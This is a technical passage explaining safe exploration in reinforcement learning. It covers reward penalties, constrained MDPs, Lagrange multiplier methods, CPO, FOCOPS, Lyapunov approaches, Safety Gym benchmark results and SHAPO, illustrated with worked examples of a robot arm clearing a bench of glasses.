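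One head and one tail multiply the agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. After 1,000 rounds, its expected wealth is about 1.5 × 10²³, but it needs at least 558 heads to break even, which happens in about one run in 7,000. Maximising expected return still favours staking everything because a few enormous fortunes outweigh all the losses, but a single agent cannot use the winnings from other runs. Unlike the destroyed robot, the agent can in principle win back any loss, so the two meanings of ergodicity are separate.

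Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained PPO to choose the stake. In 100 test runs of 1,000 rounds, the median final wealth was 0.00025. When they changed the reward to the increase in the logarithm of wealth, the median rose to 5,645. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, so the average over runs matches the average over time. Under this reward, the best stake is a quarter of the agent's wealth. They could choose this reward because they knew the rules of the game. In unknown environments, algorithms must estimate a suitable correction from data, and Baumann and colleagues report that researchers have tried existing methods only on relatively simple tasks.

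## Is a penalty in the reward enough?

Penalising harm in the reward is often enough to make free exploration acceptable. If knocking over a glass subtracts 10 from the return, a robot arm that maximises return should learn to leave glasses alone, and the designer doesn't have to forbid anything. But a model-free learner discovers a penalty only by incurring it, and the designer rarely knows beforehand how large the penalty should be.

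### Learning a penalty by paying it

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a hazardous one whose reward, penalty included, is lower by Δ. A softmax policy with one score per action starts at a probability of one half each. The agent takes one action per update, and the algorithm follows the exact expected gradient with step size α = 0.1. (The arithmetic in this example, and in the later one about clearing a bench, is the author's own.)

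Let p be the probability of the hazardous action. Each update lowers its score by αΔp(1 − p) and raises the other score by the same amount, so the difference between the scores changes by twice that. The slope of p with respect to this difference is p(1 − p). In the continuous-time approximation, with t counting updates,

dp/dt = −2αΔ × p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from p = 1/2 down to some lower probability q gives the number of updates:

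t = [1/q − 1/(1 − q) + 2 log((1 − q)/q)] / (2αΔ)

The expected number of hazardous actions along the way is the integral of p over the same period:

N = [2 − 1/(1 − q) + log((1 − q)/q)] / (2αΔ)

With Δ = 1, the probability falls to 1% after about 540 updates, and by then the agent has taken the hazardous action about 28 times. With Δ = 10, it falls to 1% after about 54 updates and about 3 hazardous actions.

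The total keeps growing because p never reaches zero. Once p is small, it is close to 1/(2αΔt), so with Δ = 1 every tenfold increase in the number of updates adds between 11 and 12 hazardous actions. After a million updates the total is about 66. This slow decline in p is typical of the method. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that the shortfall in return shrinks in proportion to 1/t when the gradient is exact. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (2020) argues that the probabilities should not converge any faster, since the total loss in such problems is known to grow with the logarithm of time. A learner that stopped trying poor-looking actions sooner would sometimes abandon a good one after a few unlucky trials.

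The example makes learning look easier than it is, because it uses an exact gradient, which already contains the rewards of both actions. A real learner works from noisy samples and may need smaller steps. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) bounds the total loss of the sampled version if the learning rate is small enough relative to the gap between the best action and the next best. In the example, reducing the step size to 0.01 raises the number of hazardous actions from 28 to about 280.

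Raising the penalty reduces the number of hazardous actions only up to a point. The agent chooses its first action before any update, so the expected number is at least 0.5 whatever the penalty. If Δ is larger because the harm itself is worse, the total harm on the way to 1% stays the same, at 28 accidents of size 1 or about 3 of size 10. The agent may also have to learn to avoid the hazard separately in each situation. With separate scores for 50 situations, this would take about 1,400 hazardous actions, although a neural network might generalise from one situation to the next.

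### Choosing the size of the penalty

With a fixed penalty, the algorithm maximises

J(π) − c × J_C(π)

where J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected amount of harm and c is the penalty coefficient. Suppose the arm can clear a bench in a fast way, which earns a return of 10 and breaks 4 glasses per run on average, or in a careful way, which earns 4 and breaks none. The owner accepts one broken glass per run on average. The best policy within that limit uses the fast way in a quarter of runs and earns 5.5.

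No fixed coefficient c reliably produces this policy. After the penalty, the fast way is worth 10 − 4c and the careful way is worth 4. If c is below 1.5, the arm does best by always being fast, and it breaks 4 glasses per run. If c is above 1.5, it does best by always being careful, which leaves the allowance unused and earns only 4. At exactly 1.5, every mixture of the two is worth the same, so the penalised reward does not favour the right one.

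Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the general problem that a coefficient sets a trade-off between harm and performance, while the designer cares about the level of harm. They also give an example in which every coefficient either breaks the limit or keeps harm further below it than necessary, which greatly reduces performance. The coefficient has no natural unit and rarely transfers from one task to another, so designers find it by trial and error. In one of their experiments, which compressed a neural network to half its size, the search took seven full training runs. That was supervised learning, where a failed run wastes only computing time, but each run by an agent learning in the real world would also do harm.

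Results from reinforcement learning are similar. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that ignored the hazard at a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned the task at 5. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight coefficients between 0.3 and 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return at every tested coefficient up to 1 on one task, up to 10 on two and up to 30 on the other two. The coefficient needed also depends on the scale of the harm signal. When *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reduced the harm signal for falling into a hole, the coefficient had to be raised to give similar results.

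### Keeping harm apart from reward

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, lets the designer state the acceptable level of harm directly. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost signal, which gives a number cₜ for the harm done at each step, and a limit d. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ]

There may be several costs, each with its own limit. For the arm, the reward measures progress in clearing the bench, the cost counts broken glasses, and d = 1. Doubling the reward doubles the right penalty coefficient, but the limit is still one glass. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits help with accountability, because relaxing a limit visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a coefficient has the same effect but can look like routine tuning.

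Under this definition, discounting makes late harm count for less, but designers can avoid this by adding up the costs of a run without discounting. The limit also applies to an average over runs, so a policy that breaks 100 glasses in one run out of 100 and none in the others meets a limit of 1. In one simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a constrained method had an average cost of 1.02 per run during training. At least 90% of its runs had no cost, but the worst 1% had costs of 39 or more.

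### Letting the algorithm set the price

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to let the algorithm adjust the penalty as it learns. The Lagrangian combines return and cost into one number:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and if it is exactly at the limit, every λ gives the same L. In both of these cases, L equals J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

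Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, cite a proof that in a CMDP it doesn't matter whether the policy or the penalty is chosen first. They assume that some policy stays strictly below every limit. An algorithm can therefore also look for the right penalty and optimise the policy against it. For the arm, the right penalty is 1.5, which makes the fast and careful ways equally good. That penalty doesn't determine how often to use each one, so the algorithm has to adjust both the penalty and the policy.

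Primal-dual algorithms do this by taking turns. They move the policy uphill on L, using the advantage for reward minus λ times the advantage for cost, and they move λ downhill. The slope of L in λ is −(J_C(π) − d), which gives the update rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K × (J_C(π) − d))

where K is the multiplier's learning rate. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that this turns PPO into a constrained method with relatively small changes to the code. The designer still has to choose K, but this is easier than choosing a coefficient. On a classification task, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values for both. None of the fixed coefficients came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the learning rates did.

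### Why the price lags behind the behaviour

The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Suppose the arm initially uses the fast way in 10% of runs, with λ = 0 and K = 0.1. At each update, the algorithm measures the policy's expected cost exactly, adjusts λ, then takes a natural gradient step of size 0.1.

1. The careful start costs only 0.4 glasses per run, so the price stays at zero. The fast way earns more, and the arm uses it more often. After 2 updates, the expected cost passes the limit of 1.
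2. The price now rises at every update, but until it reaches 1.5 the fast way still pays better. After 10 updates, the price is 1.3 and the arm breaks 3.6 glasses per run.
3. At update 11 the price passes 1.5 and the arm starts to become more careful. It is still over the limit, so the price keeps rising.
4. After 19 updates, the expected cost is back below the limit, at 0.94. By now the price is 3.0, twice what it should be, and over the following updates the arm almost gives up the fast way.
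5. The price falls slowly, because a policy can be at most one glass below the limit. It drops below 1.5 at update 37, and the arm begins to speed up again. After 54 updates, it is over the limit once more, at 1.5 glasses per run.

The penalty weight rises by 0.1 for each glass by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. These excesses must total 15 glasses before the weight reaches 1.5 and the arm has any incentive to turn back.

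Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the cycle in terms of control theory. The update rule is an integral controller, which reacts to the accumulated error, and its output typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error. They saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They also note that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

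A larger K shortens the delay. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments it made the oscillations smaller and eventually removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current excess, so the multiplier reacts at once, and the other responds to rising cost. In the bench example, a proportional term with a weight of 1 lowers the peak from 3.6 glasses to 2.1, which is still above the limit, and the cost then settles near the limit.

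In their tests, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations while keeping returns high, but *Saute RL* found no significant difference from the ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation, though only in simulation, with a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier. It finds the problem worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state, because the network may penalise safe states near a hazard or stop penalising states that are still dangerous.

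### Average, last policy or every policy?

A claim that an algorithm "satisfies the constraint" can mean that the cost is within the limit on average across all the policies tried in training, for the last policy, or for every policy tried. The bench example shows how much these meanings can differ.

| Training stops after | Average cost over all policies | Cost of the last policy | Policies over the limit |
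|---|---|---|---|
| 19 updates | 2.45 | 0.94 | 17 of 20 |
| 54 updates | 0.99 | 1.50 | 18 of 55 |

When constraint violations are averaged over training, careful policies can offset harmful ones. Müller and colleagues call this error cancellation and observe that an algorithm could exceed the limit in every second run and still have a perfect score. Until recently, the guarantees for primal-dual algorithms that learn in an unknown environment allowed this cancellation. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) compare the guarantees of policy gradient algorithms and report that most of the earlier ones control only the average violation. They warn that individual policies can exceed the limit even when that average is zero.

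Müller and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on a small random problem with five states and five actions, designed so that reward and safety conflict. The standard algorithm kept violating the limit for as long as they ran it. Changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller. Stooke and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because they sped up only the multiplier, while the standard algorithm uses one rate for both the multiplier and the policy.

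They damp the oscillations by adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. They proved that the sum of all violations, without letting runs under the limit offset those over it, then grows at most as K^0.93, where K is now the number of runs. The share of runs that exceed the limit by any given margin therefore tends to zero, but halving the bound on that share takes about 20,000 times as many runs. Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, improved the bound on the sum to roughly the square root of K, so halving the bound on the share takes only about four times as many runs.

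Montenegro and colleagues also restrain the multiplier, by adding (ω/2)λ² to the Lagrangian in the notation used here, and prove that the last policy comes close to the best allowed one. They show that this amounts to a penalty of 1/(2ω) times the square of the excess cost. In the bench example, the final policy would exceed the limit by 1.5ω, or 0.15 glasses for ω = 0.1. Reducing ω shrinks this excess but raises the penalty coefficient. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one usually match the limit exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients make learning noisier and can make the agent too cautious. The designer can instead set the limit slightly lower than necessary.

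A designer who trains an agent in a simulator needs a guarantee about the last policy. If the agent learns in the real world, every policy matters, and neither of the weaker guarantees is enough. Müller and colleagues point out that no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without violating constraints unless it has further information, because otherwise the only way to find out that an action is unsafe is to try it.

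### When a price is enough

Many harms are minor, frequent and reversible, and a penalty or a multiplier works well for these. Stooke and colleagues give wear and tear on a robot's parts as an example of something worth limiting. If a motor runs a little too hard one week and less hard the next, the total wear may be the same, so it makes sense to limit the average over training. The same reasoning doesn't work for injuries, because being careful later doesn't undo them.

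The penalised event has to be frequent because the algorithm estimates its rate from a limited number of runs. Suppose a policy causes an accident in one run out of 10,000, ten times the permitted rate. In 99% of batches of 100 runs, the algorithm sees no accident and lowers the penalty weight or leaves it at zero. When an accident does happen, the estimated rate jumps to one in 100, and the algorithm raises the weight as if the policy were a hundred times as dangerous as it is.

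Ramirez and colleagues do recommend fixed penalties for soft preferences, where there is no one right level of harm, and accept that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. If a company knows that each broken glass costs it 2 euros, and nothing else about the breakage matters, it can subtract 2 euros from the reward for each one and let the arm break glasses when that is profitable.

Where a limit is needed, the multiplier is a good first choice. It added only about 5% to training time in one of Ramirez and colleagues' tests and 2% in another. A multiplier that never stops rising is also a sign that the agent may be unable to meet the limit. *GUARD* (2023), which compared several families of constrained methods on simulated robots, found Lagrangian methods the most effective at keeping the constrained quantity low, though agents trained with them struggled to earn reward with robot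 arms.

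## How do constrained methods limit each policy update?

A multiplier increases the penalty for harm only after the harm has happened. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which predicts how much harm the next policy would cause before the agent runs it and looks for an update that keeps the predicted harm within the limit. They called it the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee that every policy tried in training nearly satisfies the limits.

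CPO extends TRPO, which lets each new policy differ from the old one by at most a small KL divergence δ. This limits how much the behaviour changes in one update, but harm can still build up over many updates. In the bench example, the fast way breaks 4 glasses per run, the careful way breaks none, and the limit is an average of 1 per run. If the arm starts out using the fast way in 10% of runs and δ is 0.01, TRPO raises that share to about 15%, 20% and 25% in its first three updates. Because the fast way earns more, TRPO keeps raising the share, and in fewer than 20 updates the arm always uses the fast way and breaks 4 glasses per run. With exact estimates, CPO takes the same first steps but stops at 25%, where the expected number of broken glasses equals the limit. On the same problem, the multiplier method reached 3.6 broken glasses per run before the number began to fall.

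### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not run yet

Measuring a new policy's true cost requires running it, so CPO estimates the cost from the old policy's runs, just as TRPO estimates the return. A second critic estimates the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more cost an action leads to than the old policy's average in the same state. When the arm is fast in 25% of runs, the average cost is 1 glass, so the fast way has a cost advantage of 4 − 1 = 3 glasses and the careful way has a cost advantage of 0 − 1 = −1.

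With π as the old policy, each update solves

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d

and average KL divergence ≤ δ

Both averages are over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. The algorithm can calculate them from recorded data with the same probability ratios that TRPO uses.

The left side of the cost limit is a surrogate for the new policy's true cost. It is accurate for very small changes to the policy, but it ignores that the new policy will visit different states. If an arm begins to reach further across the bench, it may get close to glasses it never came near before, and the old runs contain little or no data about those positions.

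### Solving for the step

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, so CPO simplifies the problem. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the expected return, b the gradient of the expected cost, and H the Fisher information matrix. Let c = J_C(π) − d be the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit, which is negative while the policy is below it. CPO then solves

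maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

The first condition replaces the cost surrogate with a straight-line approximation, and the second replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid and the cost limit is a flat wall that may cut through it. The best step has the form

x = s × H⁻¹(g − λb)

where s sets the length of the step and λ is a price on cost. With a single cost, the algorithm has to find only these two numbers, however many parameters the network has, and Achiam and colleagues derived a formula for them. If the ordinary TRPO step already respects the limit, λ is zero and CPO takes that step.

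This λ has the same role as the Lagrange multiplier in primal-dual methods, but CPO calculates it from scratch at every update, which avoids the lag described earlier.

For example, a policy might have two parameters, one for the arm's speed and one for how high the hand travels above the bench. Each additional unit of speed raises the return by 3 and the cost by 4 glasses, while each additional unit of height lowers the cost by 3 glasses and leaves the return unchanged. The policy is exactly at its cost limit. For simplicity, H is the identity matrix, so with δ = 0.01 the step can be at most √0.02 ≈ 0.141 long.

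| Update | Change in speed | Change in height | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | +0.141 | 0 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| CPO | +0.085 | +0.113 | +0.25 | 0 |
| CPO's recovery step | −0.113 | +0.085 | −0.34 | −0.71 |

TRPO's update makes the arm faster without changing the hand's height. CPO's update also makes the arm faster, but raises the hand enough to cancel the extra breakage, with a Lagrange multiplier λ of 0.48 per broken glass. CPO's improvement in return is about 40% smaller than TRPO's.

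### Recovery and the safety margin

CPO uses the recovery step in the last row of the table when the policy is so far over its limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. This step lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows, without regard to its effect on the return. In this example, one update can remove at most 0.71 glasses of expected cost. If a bad update leaves the arm 2 glasses over its limit and the gradients stay the same, two recovery steps reduce the excess to 0.59 glasses, and the third can reach the limit. Between updates, the arm collects a full batch of data with the current policy, so it keeps breaking too many glasses while it recovers.

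The straight-line approximation can also be wrong, so CPO checks each proposed step against the recorded data. It shortens the step until the original surrogate predicts a cost within the limit and the KL divergence is small enough. This check catches errors in the approximation but not in the surrogate itself.

Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin by replacing the cost C with a larger one, C⁺ = C + Δ, and applying the limit to C⁺. In most of their experiments, Δ was the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as estimated by a small neural network that they retrained at every update. A robot with a 30% chance of crossing a boundary soon would then incur a cost of 0.3 even though it had not crossed yet. Since Δ is never negative, a policy that keeps C⁺ within the limit also keeps C within it. C⁺ also makes learning easier, because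 it assigns a cost to situations near the boundary as well as to actual crossings. But the network learns from the robot's own experience, so it cannot reliably predict a danger that the robot has never encountered.

### How much can one update exceed the limit?

If the constrained problem has a solution and CPO solves it exactly, the new policy π′ satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

The last term has the same form as the bound on how much return a TRPO update can lose, except that ε is now the largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the expected cost may exceed its limit by up to about 1,400ε. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

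The factor is this large because small changes in behaviour can accumulate into large changes in the states that the agent visits. The proof measures the change in the distribution of visited states by adding up the absolute changes in probability over all states. It then has three steps:

1. If the new policy visited the same states as the old one, the surrogate would be exact. The error is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ) times the change in the distribution of states.
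2. That change is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average shift in the action probabilities. For γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 198.
3. The trust region keeps the average shift below √(δ/2), which is 0.07 for δ = 0.01.

Multiplying the last two numbers gives 14, but two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, even when they have no states in common. At these settings, the trust region therefore guarantees nothing about which states the new policy will visit. Using 2 instead of 14 lowers the bound on the excess to 200ε, and this bound holds without any trust region. The KL limit improves on it only when δ is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the usual value.

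Even 200ε can be much larger than the true increase. Suppose the update makes the arm 5 percentage points more likely to knock over a glass in one state it rarely visits. Then ε is at least 0.05, so the bound is at least 10 extra glasses with the factor of 200 and at least 70 with the factor of 1,400. The true increase would be close to zero if the state remained rare, but the bound must also hold if the new policy visits that state all the time.

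Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that subtracts the possible error in advance. It would keep every policy within its limits if the first policy was within them and all the estimates were exact. They rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. CPO gives up this guarantee to take larger steps, just as TRPO gave up a guarantee of steady improvement.

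Sampling error adds to all this. Suppose the arm is fast in 25% of its runs and CPO estimates the expected cost from a batch of 100, with a standard error of 0.17 glasses. If the batch happens to contain too few broken glasses, the estimate falls below the limit and CPO makes the arm faster. Even with perfect advantage estimates, about half of the later policies would exceed the limit, by 0.14 glasses on average. That may be acceptable for broken glasses, and the owner could set the limit at 0.8 to allow for it.

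Lowering the limit does not rule out rare disasters, because the limit still applies to an average over runs. In one of CPO's test tasks, runs last up to 1,000 steps, each step outside a safe region adds 1 to the run's total, and the limit is 10. Ignoring discounting, a robot that spent all 1,000 steps outside the region in one of every 100 runs, and stayed inside in the other 99, would meet the limit exactly. Its policy would still be unsafe if leaving the region meant driving into a crowd.

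### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. Circle rewards a robot for running around a wide circle but gives it a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the robot inside the strip. In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The robots were a point that slides on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. All three were used in Circle, but only the point and the ant in Gather.

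TRPO, which did not account for the cost, exceeded the limit on these tasks, so staying within the limit meant giving up some reward. CPO came close to meeting the limits in all five experiments, and with the point robot it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit.

The multiplier method used the same kind of trust region as CPO, so the comparison mainly tests how each algorithm sets the penalty for violating the constraint. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout it. In Ant-Circle, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until around update 350, when it learned to run. The constraint cost then spiked because keeping a running ant inside the strip required a larger penalty, and the multiplier increased too slowly to provide it. Each update used 100,000 time steps, so the method had looked safe for about 35 million steps before it failed. This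 suggests that a long trouble-free start is not reliable evidence of an algorithm's safety.

Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limits but could greatly reduce the return. A high starting value might not have prevented the spike either, because the multiplier falls while the robot is safe and may be low again when the robot learns something new. The comparison with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 showed the sensitivity to the coefficient described earlier.

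These results support CPO, but the test was favourable to it. The main charts average over 5 or 10 training runs, which can hide violations in a single run, and mostly show the tightened cost that CPO was built to control. On the true cost, CPO without the safety margin exceeded the limit only slightly, and adding the margin removed almost all of that excess. The experiments tried only two learning rates for the multiplier method, and a better one might have reduced the spike.

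CPO also needed some tuning. One setting controls how far ahead the algorithm looks when it estimates cost advantages. With the longest horizon, it greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex bodies and so took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found a better value by trying three. That was harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each bad setting would have caused damage before they could reject it.

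### FOCOPS and Lyapunov methods

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, criticised CPO for combining several approximations, which often leads to updates that break the limit and need recovery steps. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, first works out the best new policy, whether or not the network can represent it. This ideal policy multiplies each action's old probability by exp((A − λA_C)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one, where λ is the weight on cost and τ controls how sharply the policy changes. FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate the ideal policy using ordinary gradient steps, which avoids inverting the Fisher matrix. In the practical version, τ is fixed and λ follows a rule much like the multiplier's, so λ can lag too. CPO's worst-case bound carries over to the ideal policy, but it may not hold for the network's approximation,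 which the agent actually uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots with a speed limit, set at half the speed that PPO reached without one. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six. The ant earned 1,830 with FOCOPS and 1,406 with CPO. At the end of training, FOCOPS was slightly over the limit on two robots, by 0.2% and 3%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. TRPO with a multiplier was almost 9% over on one robot. Of the four constrained algorithms, only CPO finished below all six limits, so its lower reward came with some extra caution. These figures describe the trained policies and do not count violations during training.

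Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, turn the limit on a whole run into a limit for every state. A Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory, gives each state a budget for future cost. In every state, the cost of the present step plus the discounted expected budget of the next state must not exceed the present budget. The starting state's budget must not exceed d, the limit on the whole run. A policy that meets both conditions also obeys the limit on the whole run. In practice, the algorithm spreads the unused part of the limit evenly over time. If the limit is 10, the current policy's expected cost is 6 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, each step may add at most (1 − 0.99) × (10 − 6) = 0.04 to the expected cost.

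One version of the method adjusts the policy's parameters to fit these limits. CPO without its final check is a special case of this version, in which the limits hold only on average over the visited states. The other version corrects each action just before the robot takes it. Suppose the old policy would drive at 1.0 m/s, the new one proposes 1.3 m/s, and the critic estimates that every extra m/s adds 0.2 to the expected cost. The proposal would add 0.06, exceeding the allowance of 0.04, so the algorithm reduces the speed to 1.2 m/s. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no provable safety guarantee, because the correction relies on the critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

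In their simulated locomotion tasks, both versions quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the multiplier method's cost hovered around it. In a harder navigation task, the robot had to limit the total energy of its collisions, and every algorithm they tested finished above the limit. They then put one of the trained policies on a real 150-kilogram robot, which covered 500 metres of office corridors and avoided the people walking there. The policy's transfer to a real robot is encouraging, but the learning took place in a simulator, so the trial doesn't show whether a robot can explore safely around people.

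### CPO in Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms, intended to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. The accompanying paper by Ray and colleagues includes a large comparison in which CPO did badly. Achiam, CPO's lead inventor, co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

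The tasks use three robots: a point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box to a target. The obstacles include forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three objectives and two levels of difficulty make 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at random in every run, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a safe path.

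Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 steps with any unsafe contact per run. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each task, for 10 million steps with the point and the car and 100 million with Doggo. The table shows their averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
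|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

If PPO finished with 125 unsafe steps per run, 100 over the limit, CPO's excess of 0.59 would mean it finished with 84, or 59 over. The multiplier methods would have finished with 27 or 28. During training, the multiplier methods had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO, and CPO had almost two thirds as many.

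Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Sampling noise alone can't explain the failure, because it would leave some policies below the limit and others above it, with an average near the limit. Ray and colleagues also left out the learned predictor that provides CPO's safety margin, which may have contributed, but CPO had come close to its limits without the margin in 2017. CPO's later success on the speed-limit tasks suggests that its reliability depends heavily on the task, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to prevent harm.

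The multiplier methods were safer but lost most of the return. With Doggo, PPO with a multiplier scored 0.00 and TRPO with a multiplier 0.05, so the robot had learned almost nothing useful. CPO scored 0.55, but its final excess was 1.07, slightly worse than PPO's with no limit. Doggo did not learn to do its tasks safely with any of the constrained algorithms. Results were better with the point robot, where TRPO with a multiplier earned 0.57 of PPO's return with an excess of 0.01.

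After CPO, some researchers, including Achiam, returned to the multiplier and tried to make it react faster, as in the control-theory method described earlier. Others continued to work on the update itself.

### Counting violations during training

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate, shown in the last column of the table, because every unsafe step does harm, even those the limit permits. If they had counted only the unsafe steps beyond the limit, a policy with 24 unsafe steps per run would count as harmless.

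The limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, or a cost rate of 0.025. An algorithm that kept to that rate for all 10 million training steps would take 250,000 unsafe steps, and Doggo's longer training would allow 2.5 million. Unsafe steps do no damage in a simulator, but for a robot among people, even perfect compliance with such a limit would be unacceptable.

The cost rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. Ray and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long training run can average away a harmful start. The rate also doesn't show whether 1,000 unsafe steps occurred in one run or were spread across 1,000 runs. A fuller report would also include the share of policies over the limit and the cost of the worst runs.

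*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark papers look only at the final policy's return and cost, which leaves out the training period. Later benchmarks have extended Safety Gym. *GUARD*, for example, lets researchers add new algorithms and set-ups.

### SHAPO and rare harmful actions

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, take the harm done during training as their main target. They also want to avoid policies whose expected cost is low but which occasionally produce a run with a very high cost, the problem that a limit on the average leaves open. Their method changes the gradient that an algorithm such as CPO or TRPO uses, and it works as follows:

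1. Calculate the ordinary gradient at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a short distance in the direction that makes the policy worse, within a small KL divergence.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this worse policy.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

The worse policy serves as a pessimistic estimate of the current one, because limited data leave the current policy's quality uncertain. The agent never acts with the worse policy. If a slight change in the parameters would make a dangerous action much more likely, the second gradient discourages that action more strongly.

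Mani and colleagues calculated the effect for a single action drawn from a Gaussian policy. Let the action lie a standard deviations from the mean and let ρ be the size of the shift. The ordinary gradient has magnitude |A| × a. For a harmful action, SHAPO's gradient has magnitude

|A| × (a − ρ) × exp( (a² − (a − ρ)²)/2 )

and for a beneficial action, a + ρ replaces a − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a harmful action 3 standard deviations from the mean gets an update 30% larger than usual, while a beneficial one at the same distance gets an update 24% smaller. At 1 standard deviation the difference is only about 1% in either case. SHAPO thus reacts more strongly to rare harmful actions and is slower to adopt rare actions that seemed to go well. The policy must still take the harmful action before the algorithm can react to it.

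SHAPO was added to CPO and three other constrained algorithms, including a controlled multiplier method, and each version was trained five times. In two Safety Gym tasks with the point robot, the experiments measured the cost rate over 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 10 per run. With two simulated walking robots, they counted every fall during 5 million steps. SHAPO improved safety, task performance or both in each comparison. It helped the multiplier method at every starting value of the multiplier tested.

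Applying the same idea to the critic alone did not make exploration safer and could raise the cost. This supports the paper's explanation that safer exploration depends on caution in the policy's own updates. The comparison somewhat favours SHAPO because its extra settings were tuned while those of the original algorithms stayed fixed. Four simulated tasks are also a narrow basis for claims about real machines.

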